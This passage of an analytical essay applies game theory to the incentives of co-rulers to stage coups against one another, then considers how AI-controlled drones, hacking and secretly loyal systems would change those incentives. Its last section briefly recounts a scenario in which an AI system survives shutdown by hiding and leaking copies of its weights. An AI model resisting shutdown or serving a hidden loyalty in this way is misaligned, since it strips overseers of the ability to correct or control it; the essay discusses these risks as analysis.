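1 − (1 − q)^(n−1).

If each rival independently has a chance q = 0.3 of attacking, the chance that at least one attacks is 0.3 with two rulers and 0.51 with three. To keep that chance at or below 0.4, each rival's chance can be no higher than about 0.23 with three rulers and 0.12 with five. Ada could therefore trust each of four colleagues much more than she would trust Bruno alone and still have more reason to strike.

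The calculation treats the rivals' decisions as independent. If they would attack only together, the chance of an attack is q regardless of the number of plotters, and Ada can still tolerate 0.4. The calculation also assumes that any attacker will target Ada. If each attacker instead picks one victim at random, Ada can tolerate a 0.45 chance of each rival attacking with three rulers and 0.48 with five, which is more than she could tolerate from Bruno alone. Having more rulers therefore makes Ada less safe when a coup must remove the whole government, but slightly safer when each attacker targets only one colleague.

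A coup that has to remove every rival is also harder when there are more of them. If Ada's strike has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each rival, it disables both rivals in a group of three 81 per cent of the time, and all four in a group of five 66 per cent of the time. These figures assume that success against one rival does not make success against another more likely. If all the rivals' robots shared one flaw, a strike that exploited it would work against everybody or nobody, and the chance would stay at 90 per cent. Better weapons remove most of the protection that a larger group gives. With a 99 per cent chance against each rival, a strike disables all four 96 per cent of the time.

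To combine the two effects, suppose that complete success is worth 89 to Ada and that a strike that leaves any rival standing is worth nothing. With one rival, F is still 80. The other payoffs stay the same.

| Rulers | Chance of complete success | F | Break-even belief | Chance of attack Ada can tolerate from each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 81% | 72 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
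| 5 | 66% | 58 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

Disabling everyone is harder in a larger group, which raises Ada's break-even belief, but not by enough to make up for the extra people who might attack her. The table may still understate the danger in large groups, because it gives victory the same value in every row even though a ruler who overthrows four partners takes over four shares of the government instead of one.

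### The ruler who stays out

Ada could attack Bruno and leave Carla alone. She would then have to think about what Carla does next, because Ada would lose some of her drones even if the raid succeeded, while Carla's force would be untouched.

Suppose there is an even chance that Carla defeats whichever of them wins. A surprise attack on Bruno is then worth 40 to Ada instead of 80, and an open fight is worth 15 instead of 30. Attacking a peaceful Bruno leaves her 60 worse off than keeping the arrangement, while waiting when he is hostile leaves her only 15 worse off than attacking. Her break-even belief that Bruno is hostile therefore doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. With a one-in-four chance that Carla steps in, it is 0.64.

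This protection depends on Carla being able to act after the fight. If Ada could take over Bruno's robots within an hour, she might come out stronger than Carla. Carla would then have to attack during the fight or risk being attacked next. Ada might still be deterred, but a fight between two rulers would be more likely to draw in the third.

Once shooting has begun, staying out can protect a ruler more than strength does. Game theorists call a gunfight among three people a truel. Suppose that Ada always hits, Bruno hits two times in three and Carla hits one time in three. They shoot in turn, Carla first, then Bruno, then Ada, until one is left. Carla's best first move is to miss on purpose. If she killed Ada, Bruno would have the next shot at her. If she misses, Bruno shoots at Ada, who is the greater danger to him, and if he misses, Ada kills him. Either way, Carla gets the first shot at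 the survivor. She survives 40 per cent of the time, Bruno 38 per cent and Ada 22 per cent, so the better the shot, the lower the chance of survival. If Carla aimed her first shot at Ada, her own chance would fall to 31 per cent.

Rulers may also stay out because they want somebody else to do the fighting. Suppose that Bruno is plainly preparing to attack everyone. If nobody stops him, each of the others loses 60. Any one of them could stop him alone, but would lose 30 by doing so. If Ada is the only other ruler, she strikes, because losing 30 is better than losing 60. If Carla could also stop him, each hopes that the other will. When both reason in the same way, each strikes with probability one half, and a quarter of the time nobody does. With four rulers who could stop him, each strikes about one time in five, and nobody does about 40 per cent of the time. Andreas Diekmann analysed this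 problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Waiting for someone else to act also makes a mistaken strike on a peaceable Bruno less likely, but only because it makes every strike less likely, including one that would have saved the government.

### Allies who would turn on each other

Ada could ask Carla to help remove Bruno instead of fearing that she will intervene. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin asked which groups can hold power when nobody can make a binding promise. They published the final version in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies*. In a simple case of their model, each person has a fixed strength. Any group with more than half the total strength can remove everyone else, and those who remain share what the victims had. Everyone therefore wants to be in a small ruling group, but not one that will remove them later.

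Let Ada's strength be 3, Bruno's 4 and Carla's 5. The total is 12, so any two of them hold more than half and could remove the third. But the weaker survivor could not trust the stronger, who would then hold more than half of the remaining strength. If Ada helped Bruno to remove Carla, Bruno would have 4 out of 7 and could remove Ada. Carla could likewise remove either Ada or Bruno after allying with them. Ada therefore refuses every offer and Bruno refuses Carla's, so no pair forms and all three survive.

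Acemoglu and colleagues call a ruling group self-enforcing if no part of it could remove the rest and then hold together. A group of three can be self-enforcing if any two who removed the third would then fall apart. The economists therefore suggest that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones, in which one member is nearly always stronger than the other.

The exception is an exact tie. If all three had a strength of 4, any two could remove the third and then share power, since neither could remove the other. In this model, three equally strong rulers are less safe than three whose strengths differ slightly.

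Other distributions of strength lead to elimination:

| Strengths | Who survives | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | all three | every pair would fall apart |
| 3, 4, 8 | only 8 | 8 is more than 3 + 4 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | together they have 12 out of 22, and they can trust one another afterwards |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7 and 10 | 10 is less than 4 + 7, so these three can hold together |

In the third row, the other rulers remove the strongest, Diego. He is stronger than any two of them combined, so anyone who helped him remove a colleague could be removed next. Ada, Bruno and Carla do not pose this danger to one another, so they combine against him. He would still be removed if his strength were 8. Bruno and Carla could then trust him, because together they would be stronger than he is, but members of a ruling group share power in proportion to their strength, so both would get larger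 shares in a group with Ada, who is weaker than Diego. Diego would be safer with a strength of 2. He, Ada and Bruno could then trust one another and would have 9 of the total strength of 14, and they would remove Carla, who would now be the strongest.

If all the rulers have nearly the same strength, a group of three can last. A group of four, five or six cannot, because its three strongest members hold a majority and can remove the others. A group of seven can last because three members are too few to prevail, and any group of four, five or six that took over would itself break up. The next stable size is fifteen.

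In the model, the stronger group wins whoever moves first, so surprise gives no advantage. If striking first multiplied an attacker's strength relative to the victims' by more than 1.4, Carla, with a strength of 5, could remove the other two, with a combined strength of 7, without an ally. Bruno would need a factor of more than 2, and Ada more than 3. In the earlier example, drones count for 1.5 times their number in a first strike and half their number when surprised, so the factor is 3. Carla or Bruno could then seize power alone, and a coalition would not protect any of the three rulers.

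For power sharing to last, rulers must also know who is stronger. If Ada and Bruno each believe they would dominate the other once Carla was gone, both will agree to remove her, even though one of them is wrong.

### How a third party can set two rulers against each other

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagined two armed watchmen who patrol the same building and are each tempted to shoot on sight. Both would be safer with an enforceable agreement to be a little slower to fire, but a figure in the dark may be a burglar. If a watchman has Ada's payoffs and is sure that his colleague would hold fire and a burglar would shoot, he should hold fire only if the chance of meeting a burglar is below 0.4. Schelling noted that having to guard against other attackers weakens the incentive for two parties to relax their alarms together, although some relaxation still helps both. Ada and Bruno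 would face this difficulty in any bargain over their sensors, because Carla would not be bound by it.

Unlike Schelling's burglar, who is merely present, a third party may want two others to attack each other. Arthur Lee Burns of the Australian National University studied this possibility in a 1959 memorandum on what he called catalytic war. According to Schelling's summary, a mischievous outsider can provoke war between two suspicious parties with an openly hostile act that either might blame on the other.

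Suppose an explosion destroys one of Ada's hangars. She thinks either Bruno did it to begin an attack or Carla did it to make her blame him. If these seem equally likely, the chance that Bruno is attacking is 0.5, which is above Ada's break-even belief, so she strikes him. If she thinks Carla is twice as likely to be responsible, the chance falls to one third and she holds back. Ada's knowledge that Carla would gain from a fight therefore protects Bruno, even when he is guilty, because he can rely on Ada to suspect Carla.

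Burns also considered warning systems that let one side see what the other's radar is detecting. If Ada could see that Bruno's sensors had picked up the same intruder, she would have some evidence that a third party was involved.

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that mischief cannot start a war until somebody decides to attack, so war can be prevented by influencing that decision as well as by preventing the mischief. If Ada's drones can survive a surprise attack, she can spend a day examining the hangar. Bruno knows this, so he does not have to fear that she will panic, and he can wait too. It may be enough for each to verify that the other is not treating the explosion as the start of a war, even if they disagree about who was responsible.

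Schelling also warned that after the immediate danger had passed, both sides might still have their forces on high alert, and whoever stood down first would be exposed. He suggested that rivals plan in advance how to stand down together, and accept temporary inspections that they would refuse in ordinary times. With three rulers, Ada and Bruno would also need Carla to stand down, and she would have good reason to delay if she had planted the bomb.

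Provocation can work even when everyone knows its source. Baliga and Sjöström study an extremist who openly wants one side to attack and can only make a public statement. In the earlier example of the fear spiral, where costs of attack are spread evenly between 0 and 10, two rulers keep the peace 69 per cent of the time.

Now let Carla play the extremist. She wants Ada to attack Bruno, and she knows Ada's cost of attacking, which Bruno does not. She would share Ada's losses if Bruno caught Ada unprepared, so she does not want to anger him for nothing. Solving the two economists' equations for these numbers gives:

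| Ada's cost of attacking | What Carla does | What Ada does |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.71 | keeps quiet | attacks anyway |
| 1.71 to 3 | insults Bruno in public | attacks, but would have held back without the insult |
| above 3 | keeps quiet | holds back |

When Bruno hears the insult, he knows that Ada is in the middle group and will attack, so he attacks too unless he is a committed dove. The probability that he attacks is therefore one half. Ada can predict this, and at those odds she does better to strike if her cost is below 3. Each correctly predicts what the other will do, and the chance of peace falls from 69 to 57 per cent.

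Carla's silence also does harm. She doesn't need to speak if Ada is already determined to attack, so her silence makes Bruno slightly more suspicious of Ada. He puts the chance that Ada will attack at 20 per cent, up from 17 per cent without an extremist, and attacks if his own cost is below 1.79. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog doesn't bark because it knows the intruder.

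Bruno would be foolish to ignore Carla if he expected Ada to respond to her, and Ada is in the same position. Baliga and Sjöström argue that even a joint agreement to ignore the extremist might not hold, and they leave open how far the two sides could undo the damage by exchanging messages of their own. They give Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped to set off the Second Intifada, as a real example of such a provocation. The model depends on the extremist knowing one side's intentions well, so Ada's closest ally in the government could provoke the two sides more easily than a stranger could.

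A third ruler can also change what Ada should reveal about her weapons. Suppose she might have a secret weapon. Bruno is greedy and would attack her if he thought the chance that she had it was below 0.3. Carla fears the weapon and would attack to destroy it if she thought the chance was above 0.5. If Ada faced only Bruno, she would show him the weapon whenever she had it, so he would take silence to mean that she didn't. If she faced only Carla, she would show that she had no weapon whenever that was true, so Carla would take silence to mean that she had one. Facing both, Ada has a reason to stay silent whether or not she has the weapon, since showing it could provoke Carla and showing that she lacks it could provoke Bruno.

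If both rivals think there is a 40 per cent chance that Ada has the weapon, neither attacks. Carla would attack if an inspector revealed that Ada had the weapon, and Bruno would attack if the inspector revealed that she did not. Baliga and Sjöström prove this for a single opponent whose motive is uncertain, and note that several opponents with different motives can have the same effect. The result requires a range of probabilities that deters the greedy rival, Bruno, without alarming the fearful one, Carla. If Bruno were deterred only when he thought the weapon at least 60 per cent likely, there would be no such range.

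### Attackers whom nobody has counted

Every calculation so far has assumed that Ada knows who the players are. Dam (2026) drops that assumption in *First Attack, Final Offensive*. Dam starts from the Dark Forest argument, named after Liu Cixin's 2008 novel, that a civilisation should strike any other as soon as it detects it. The model applies to any agent that has found another nearby and wants to survive for as long as possible. The agent can strike, collaborate or do neither. It cannot be sure that it has found everyone, and an unseen party may attack the agent, help it or attack the one it has found, perhaps in response to the agent's choice. Dam calls this situation an open roster.

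In one of Dam's examples, restated here with Ada and Bruno, Bruno is certain to attack in every period after the first, and each attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying Ada. Her strike has a 90 per cent chance of destroying him. Even without an attack, she has only a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period. Over three periods, she can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of them if she strikes and 1.91 if she does nothing, so she should strike if nobody else is involved.

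An unseen party could reverse this by protecting her if she does nothing and attacking her if she strikes. At worst, striking would then leave her 0.9 periods worse off. The advantage of striking when nobody else acts is 0.72, so it remains the better choice under every possible belief about outsiders only if the chance that one of them acts is at most

0.72 / (0.72 + 0.9), or about 0.445.

Dam proves that this threshold is below one half for every course of action, including collaboration and doing nothing. For a strike, it falls towards zero as the number of later periods grows, and in this example it is 0.039 with two hundred later periods. So if there is a 50% chance that somebody unseen will act, the argument for striking fails even against a ruler who is certain to attack, unless Ada has some further idea of what the unseen person would do.

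Unseen parties can also have effects that nobody would plan for. In another of Dam's examples, one party's strike reveals it to a weak attacker, who attacks it at once. A stronger attacker then thinks that this party may already be gone and uses its only attack elsewhere. The party that struck first can expect to be alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven periods, compared with 1.97 if it had done nothing, although it threatened neither attacker.

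Dam also proves that if nobody unseen can act, an agent's choice depends only on what it knows about the others. A small group of rulers who know one another comes much closer to this condition than civilisations do. Ada may be unsure of Carla's intentions, but she knows Carla is there and can include that doubt in her estimates. However, the condition covers everyone who could act in time, including those outside the government. An unseen foreign army, deputy with the control codes or intruder in the robots' software would break it.

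How quickly such outsiders could respond makes a large difference. Against a certain aggressor over six later periods, Dam's threshold is 0.398 if an outsider can respond at once and 0.768 if a response takes five periods. These figures do not carry over directly to Ada, because Dam's agent cares only about how long it survives, while she also values what she shares with the others. But if a coup would be over in a night, she can largely ignore an army that needs a week to arrive, though not a deputy who could take control of her drones before morning.

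## Dividing power so that no ruler gains by attacking

So far each ruler's share of the government has been fixed, and each could only keep it or fight. But rulers who can talk can also change the shares. If Ada is tempted to attack, Bruno could offer her another province or more of the revenue. He ought to be willing, because a fight would destroy part of what they both want.

The most serious objection to the idea that rational rulers might fight at all is that fighting is costly, so there should be some agreement both sides would prefer to war. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made the failure to reach such an agreement beforehand the central puzzle about war. An essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, calls the view of war as failed bargaining the modern paradigm.

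### The deal that should exist

In Fearon's example, two people have $100 to divide. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth 50 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. A deal lets them share the $40 that a fight would waste.

More generally, let p be Ada's chance of winning a fight, and let c_A and c_B be the damage the fight would do to her and Bruno, as fractions of everything at stake. Ada prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting, and Bruno prefers to fight only if her share is above p + c_B. The range between these limits is c_A + c_B wide, so it is never empty.

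Each ruler's share has to reflect their strength, however. If Ada would win a fight 80 per cent of the time, and fighting would do each ruler damage equal to 15 per cent of the total, she needs at least 65 per cent of the total to gain nothing by attacking. An equal split, though it looks fair, would lead her to attack.

Fearon assumes that the rulers do not enjoy gambling, that they can divide what is at stake as finely as they like, and that they know there is one true chance of victory. If each person in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would value fighting at $80, and no split could satisfy both. Comparing evidence should correct such a mistake, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength. Ada may also be unable to prove she would win without showing Bruno how, and he would then fix the weakness she planned to exploit.

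### When surprise is worth too much

Fearon begins his account of first-strike advantage with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone.

Let p_f be Ada's chance of winning if she strikes first and p_s her chance if Bruno does. She keeps the peace only if her share x is at least p_f − c_A. Bruno wins with probability 1 − p_s when he strikes first, so he keeps the peace only if his share, 1 − x, is at least 1 − p_s − c_B. That means x can be at most p_s + c_B. Some division satisfies both rulers if and only if

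p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B.

A division of power can remove the incentive to attack only if the advantage of surprise, p_f − p_s, is no greater than the rulers' combined cost of fighting. If p_f is 0.6, p_s is 0.4 and each ruler's cost is 0.15, any share for Ada from 0.45 to 0.55 works. If better weapons move p_f to 0.8 and p_s to 0.2, each ruler needs a share of at least 0.65, so no division can satisfy both. Both would still prefer an even split to an open fight, which is worth 0.35 to each, but a surprise attack is worth 0.65, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

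Fearon found that only an advantage in the chance of winning can close the bargaining range in this way. If the advantage of attacking is just smaller losses, the range narrows but does not close. If attacking makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, the range may even widen, because rulers who care most about survival will fear war more.

The two sides of the inequality, the gain from surprise and the cost of fighting, may not be independent. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) describes a model in which a strong advantage for attackers makes war likely but also smaller, quicker and less destructive. A palace coup that ends overnight fits this description. The gain from surprise is large and the cost of fighting is small, and both make a peaceful division harder to find.

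Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that most models ignore the cost of deterring an attack year after year. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of indefinite deterrence "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. If two rulers each need 0.45 of the total to prefer peace, only a tenth is left over. If guarding against each other uses up more than that, and the winner of a fight could stop paying for guards, there is again no division that satisfies both.

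Fearon doubted that surprise alone often closes the bargaining range. European leaders in July 1914 apparently had extreme views about the value of attacking first, but he found none who thought that one side would always want to attack. They had previously lived in peace with the same weapons. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range and so make other disputes harder to settle.

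He was more dismissive of the stag hunt. He thought two states could easily solve it by communicating, and that it was far-fetched to expect them to fail. Powell also considers the stag hunt a weak explanation of war unless some theory explains why players would end up in the worse equilibrium.

The work on private estimates supplies such a theory. With p_f at 0.6, p_s at 0.4 and an equal split, R is 0.5, F is 0.45, W is 0.35 and S is 0.25. A ruler loses 0.05 by attacking a peaceful rival and 0.10 by waiting for a hostile one. Because the second loss is larger, this division fails Chassang and Padró i Miquel's test. Two equal rulers pass it only if their combined cost of fighting is more than twice the advantage of surprise, whereas Fearon's condition requires only that the cost be at least as large as the advantage. A division that barely satisfies Fearon's condition therefore removes the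 predatory motive for attacking but leaves the preemptive one.

### Adding up what each ruler could take

Fearon's calculation covers two states. The extension to more rulers is worked out here from his reasoning and is not a published result. Let f_i be the chance that ruler i takes everything by striking first, and c_i the cost of the fight to that ruler. Ruler i needs a share of at least f_i − c_i. All the shares together make up 1, so if each f_i is at least as large as c_i, a division that deters every ruler exists if and only if

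(f_1 − c_1) + (f_2 − c_2) + … + (f_n − c_n) ≤ 1.

With two rulers, this is Fearon's condition. If f is 0.6 and c is 0.15, each needs a share of 0.45, and the total of 0.9 leaves room for a settlement. With three rulers whose first strikes would succeed only half the time, and c unchanged, each needs 0.35. The total is 1.05, so no division can satisfy them all. If Ada and Bruno give Carla her 0.35, one of them gets less than 0.35.

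Adding rulers therefore helps only if f falls fast enough. If all rulers are alike and c stays at 0.15, no ruler gains by attacking as long as f is at most 1/n + 0.15. The table compares this limit with f for three hypothetical kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker must overpower all the others together, assuming, as before, that surprise multiplies the attacker's drones by 1.5 and halves the victims'. In the second, the attacker must disable each rival separately, with a 90 per cent chance of success each time. In the third, a single flaw gives the attacker a 90 per cent chance of disabling everyone else at once.

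| Rulers | Highest f that allows a division | f when overpowering all rivals together | f when disabling each rival separately | f when one flaw disables everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.90 |

A peaceful division takes at least ten rulers in the first case and sixteen in the second, and it is never possible in the third. The table may also make peace in large groups look easier than it is, because it fixes the cost of a fight, c, at 0.15 of the total. If a ruler risks little beyond her own share, c shrinks as the group grows and each share gets smaller.

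The condition also leaves out attacks by allies, who may be able to take together what none of them could take alone.

Ray (2010), in *Multiple Threats to Peace*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model. Society can make binding transfers of money and everyone has full information, but many different groups might rebel. Small groups fight hard because each member's share of the prize would be large. Suppose that the cost of effort rises with its square and that society consists of ten equal groups. By Ray's formulas, each group has a 25 per cent chance of defeating the rest and can expect 15.6 per cent of the prize, net of the cost of its effort. Society could buy off any one group but not all ten at once, because that would take 156 per cent of the prize.

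Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, finds that three players can always divide a good peacefully, provided they all know the facts and keep their agreements. The two results are compatible because Gallop gives attackers no advantage from surprise and makes each player's chance of winning a three-way war proportional to strength. Those chances add up to 1 and fighting causes losses, so some division always leaves all three better off than war. In disputes over policy, however, he finds that peace may be impossible. If Ada, Bruno and Carla must choose a single policy, such as how harshly to treat protesters, their wishes may be so far apart that no compromise keeps all three from fighting. A third player gives each of the others one more opponent to attack, and the compromise has to be better for each player than any attack that player could make.

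Gallop also reports that about 15 per cent of armed disputes among more than two states become wars, compared with 2 per cent of disputes between two states. This does not show that the extra states cause the wars, since serious disputes may attract more states.

### Deals that come apart

Even if power could be divided so that no ruler would gain by attacking, the rulers may be unable to rely on that division. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which the parties cannot reach a deal they all prefer to war because at least one of them would later have reason to break it.

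A shift in strength is one reason a ruler may gain by attacking. Suppose a fight destroys a fifth of everything, and Ada would win 60 per cent of the time today but only 30 per cent once Bruno's new robots arrive next year. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to her. After the robots arrive, Bruno can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a fight and will not accept less, which leaves her at most 0.44. He may sincerely promise her half for ever, but nobody can hold him to it next year.

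The most he can do is give her all of this year's income. If she values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, that is enough to prevent an attack, but at 0.95 she attacks. Patience makes peace harder here because a patient ruler gives more weight to the long decline. She may attack even if she doesn't expect him to attack her. In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

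Powell shows that first-strike advantage works in the same way, because holding back causes a large and sudden shift of power. When Ada decides to negotiate instead of attacking, she gives Bruno the opportunity to strike first, so her chance of winning drops at once from p_f to p_s.

Dividing power is also difficult because some shares increase the holder's military strength. In 1939 Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid. If Ada gives Bruno command of the capital's barracks to keep him content, he may use his added strength to demand more next year.

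Fearon found in a separate paper that if power changes smoothly with each concession and the issue is finely divisible, the weaker side keeps yielding and nobody fights. A ruler can still lose everything this way, one district at a time. War becomes possible when a single concession brings a sudden jump in strength. In Powell's version, where fighting destroys a fixed fraction d of the total, one side's chance of winning has to jump by at least d/(1 − d). If a fight would destroy a fifth, a concession that raised Bruno's chance of winning by less than 25 percentage points would not cause one. Co-rulers should therefore compensate one another with revenue or honours where they can, and keep the barracks and the control codes out of the bargain.

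Some offices, such as supreme command, can have only one holder. Fearon thinks truly indivisible issues are rare, because people can add side payments, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. But France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who should be king of Spain, and probably nobody proposed that the candidates take turns.

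Powell argues that even these cases are commitment problems. If Ada and Bruno would each win a fight for supreme command half the time, and the fight would destroy a fifth of the command's value, each can expect 0.4 of that value from fighting and 0.5 from a coin toss. But the loser of the toss gets nothing by accepting the result and can still expect 0.4 from fighting. Taking turns has the same weakness, because the first commander could use the force to avoid handing it over.

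### Can habit and institutions hold a bargain together?

Co-rulers deal with one another every week, so they can punish cheating. The threat of punishment can enforce the lesser terms of a bargain. If Bruno withholds Ada's revenue in March, she can withhold his in April. The threat does not prevent a first strike, because a ruler killed in the strike cannot punish the attacker.

According to Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, regimes founded in rebellion typically last a very long time. They argue that rebel leaders must delegate real command during a long war, and that the fighters' shared history makes their later agreements believable. Roessler, however, found that African rulers were especially likely to exclude the allies who had helped them to power. One possible explanation for the difference is that years of fighting together build a trust that a quick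 seizure of power does not. Selection also plays a part, since rebel movements whose commanders betrayed one another early were less likely to win.

A common enemy can also deter rulers from attacking one another. Paine (2020), in *The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma*, argues that elites who fear mass rule are less willing to challenge the ruler, and names Malaysia and South Africa as cases where this fear strengthened a dictatorship. In the terms used above, a dangerous population raises c for as long as the danger lasts, because rulers who fight one another may both lose the country.

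Rulers can also bargain over strength itself. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that states create demilitarised zones to limit their own ability to attack first, and sometimes give up weapons programmes to avoid a preventive war. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by Debs and Monteiro that a visible build-up need not lead to war, because the weaker side does not start building weapons if it knows a stronger rival could strike before they were ready. Both remedies require rulers to be able to see what the others are doing.

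Constitutions, councils and oaths have no force of their own, so they can prevent an attack only by lowering f or raising c. That may be enough when the margin is small. The three rulers who together needed 1.05 could settle if each one's chance of success fell from 50 to 48 per cent, and a few officers refusing to storm the council chamber might lower it that much. The officers would provide this protection, not the constitution, and only while the rulers needed their obedience.

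## What AI-controlled force would change in the calculation

Ada's break-even belief of 0.4 came from four payoffs: R = 100, F = 80, W = 30 and S = 0. If drones and robots replace soldiers, each payoff may change, and so may her estimate of the chance that Bruno will attack.

Nobody can measure these changes yet, so the evidence consists of arguments from past coups, a few incidents with existing AI, and hypothetical scenarios.

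### Attacking without accomplices

Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people could use AI to seize power, treats this dependence as a basic protection against coups. Soldiers may refuse an illegal order or warn its target. In mature democracies they also expect other soldiers to stay loyal, so few of them attempt a coup. Robots that obey one person would remove this protection.

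Suppose that Ada needs ten officers to raid Bruno's depot, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of warning him. The raid then stays secret 60 per cent of the time. If it is worth 80 when it surprises him and 30 when it doesn't, F is 60 and her break-even belief is 0.57. If drones replace the officers, none of them can warn Bruno, so F rises to 80 and the break-even belief falls to 0.4. Her goals haven't changed, but less suspicion of Bruno is now enough to make her attack.

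Ada would not need to control most of the country's force either. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. It describes four ways to gain enough military AI. The systems may take their orders from one person, as Ada's drones do, or they may be secretly loyal to somebody outside the chain of command. An attacker may also hack them, or secretly build a new force that machines design and manufacture. The last three would let Ada turn Bruno's robots against him or strike with weapons he didn't know about.

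Hacking matters most for larger groups, because their size doesn't protect them against a single flaw that lets one ruler disable every rival at once. Forethought gives a reason to expect such flaws. If one AI project is far ahead of the others, its systems may design most of a country's weapons and reuse the same software in many of them.

F would also rise if the people Bruno governed could no longer spoil Ada's victory by refusing to cooperate. Forethought argues that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective.

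Several other changes would make striking first less attractive. Software is easy to copy, so a ruler can keep copies of the system that commands her force in many places. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system survives its own shutdown this way. It hides copies of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in data centres around the world, and later leaks them so widely that the authorities cannot get them back. Suppose Bruno keeps three copies of his command system, and Ada has an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling each. She disables all three 73 per cent of the time. If complete success is worth 89 to her and anything less is worth nothing, F falls to 65 and her break-even belief rises to 0.54. With ten copies, it rises to 0.70. But identical copies have identical flaws, so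 copying protects Bruno better against bombs than against hackers.

Rulers could also bring back the need for accomplices. Forethought recommends that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders pass through several officials or need the approval of several. If Ada's drones could not fire inside the capital without Carla's consent, Ada would again have to recruit an accomplice. But she would need the same consent to defend herself, so a ruler who accepted this rule alone would be more vulnerable to attack. The rule is safe only if everyone adopts it and can check that the others' weapons enforce it.

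### Less time to answer, and more to lose

A coup by soldiers may take all night, which gives its victim time to telephone loyal units or reach an embassy. Forethought expects advanced AI to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. Drones and robots still need time to travel, but a cyberattack can reach every target at once. Being caught off guard is worse for Bruno if he has four minutes to respond instead of a night.

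Defeat may also become permanent. A victorious general used to need some of the defeated side's officers and administrators, which gave him a reason to bargain with them. Forethought argues that a ruler with an AI workforce could replace even his closest allies and might stay in power indefinitely. In that case, an exiled co-ruler could no longer hope for the regime to collapse.

If S falls from 0 to −20 and nothing else changes, Ada's break-even belief drops from 0.4 to 0.29.

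An open fight might become less painful because many of the losses would be machines rather than people, which would make preemption more attractive. If W rises from 30 to 40, the break-even belief falls to 0.33. Preemption becomes less attractive if a fight between AI systems would wreck the power grid and everything else the rulers share.

AI can also defend and retaliate. A system that responds within seconds restores some of the response time that fast attacks take from a victim, but it will also launch by mistake more often. It might also carry out a threat after its owner's death, which human officers have little reason to do because they have to live under the winner. If Bruno believes there is an even chance that Ada's drones will kill him after he has killed her, his F falls from 80 to 40 and his break-even belief rises to 0.67. However, if Ada dies in a car crash, the system may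 mistakenly attribute her death to him.

### Would the winner be merciful?

How far S falls depends on what the winner does with the loser. In 2026, people who worry about advanced AI debated a broader version of this question, asking whether it would be worse if very powerful AI obeyed one or a few people or if many people had such AI of their own.

Those who preferred rule by a few argued that rulers have mostly been cruel out of fear, bad information or greed for scarce things. They thought a ruler with secure control of an overwhelmingly powerful AI would have no rivals to fear and could get honest advice by asking for it. He could also make everyone else rich at almost no cost to himself, and might become kinder over the years. Their opponents thought the size of the power difference matters more than the ruler's character. They cited King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the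 Congolese horribly during the same reign. They also doubted that a ruler would want an honest adviser when he could have one that agreed with him.

If the optimists are right, Bruno could expect a comfortable retirement after losing, and S would rise. But their argument depends on the winner being secure. Ada would not yet be secure on the night of the coup, and Bruno, who knows her systems, might be the only person still able to threaten her.

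The two sides nearly agreed about the case most like co-rulers, in which several people with powerful AI compete with one another. The optimists thought rivalry would bring back the fear that makes rulers cruel and reward whoever used a new weapon first. Their opponents expected the winners to be those who spent the least on ordinary people. The optimists also suggested that a small group might be safer than one ruler if it shared a single AI system built so that no member could gain from a power struggle.

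### What the arrangement is worth

R may rise, because rulers with AI-controlled force and an AI-run economy would need less public support. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil instead of taxes become less accountable to their citizens. Co-rulers who no longer had to worry about elections, strikes or mutinies would have more to share.

This does not by itself make them safer from one another, because the winner of a fight would get the same benefits. If every payoff doubled, making R 200, F 160, W 60 and S still 0, the break-even belief would stay at 0.4. That belief rises only if half of the total becomes almost as good as all of it. This may happen with money, since Ada can spend only so much, but it is less likely with status, because only one person can hold the highest office.

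AI could also weaken rulers' reasons for keeping one another in power. In Paine's account, fear of mass rule discourages elites from challenging a dictator, and police robots that never mutiny would reduce that fear. Bruno may also have kept his place because he ran the police well or brought a province's loyalty with him. If AI can run the police and the province no longer matters, Ada loses less by removing him, and F moves closer to R.

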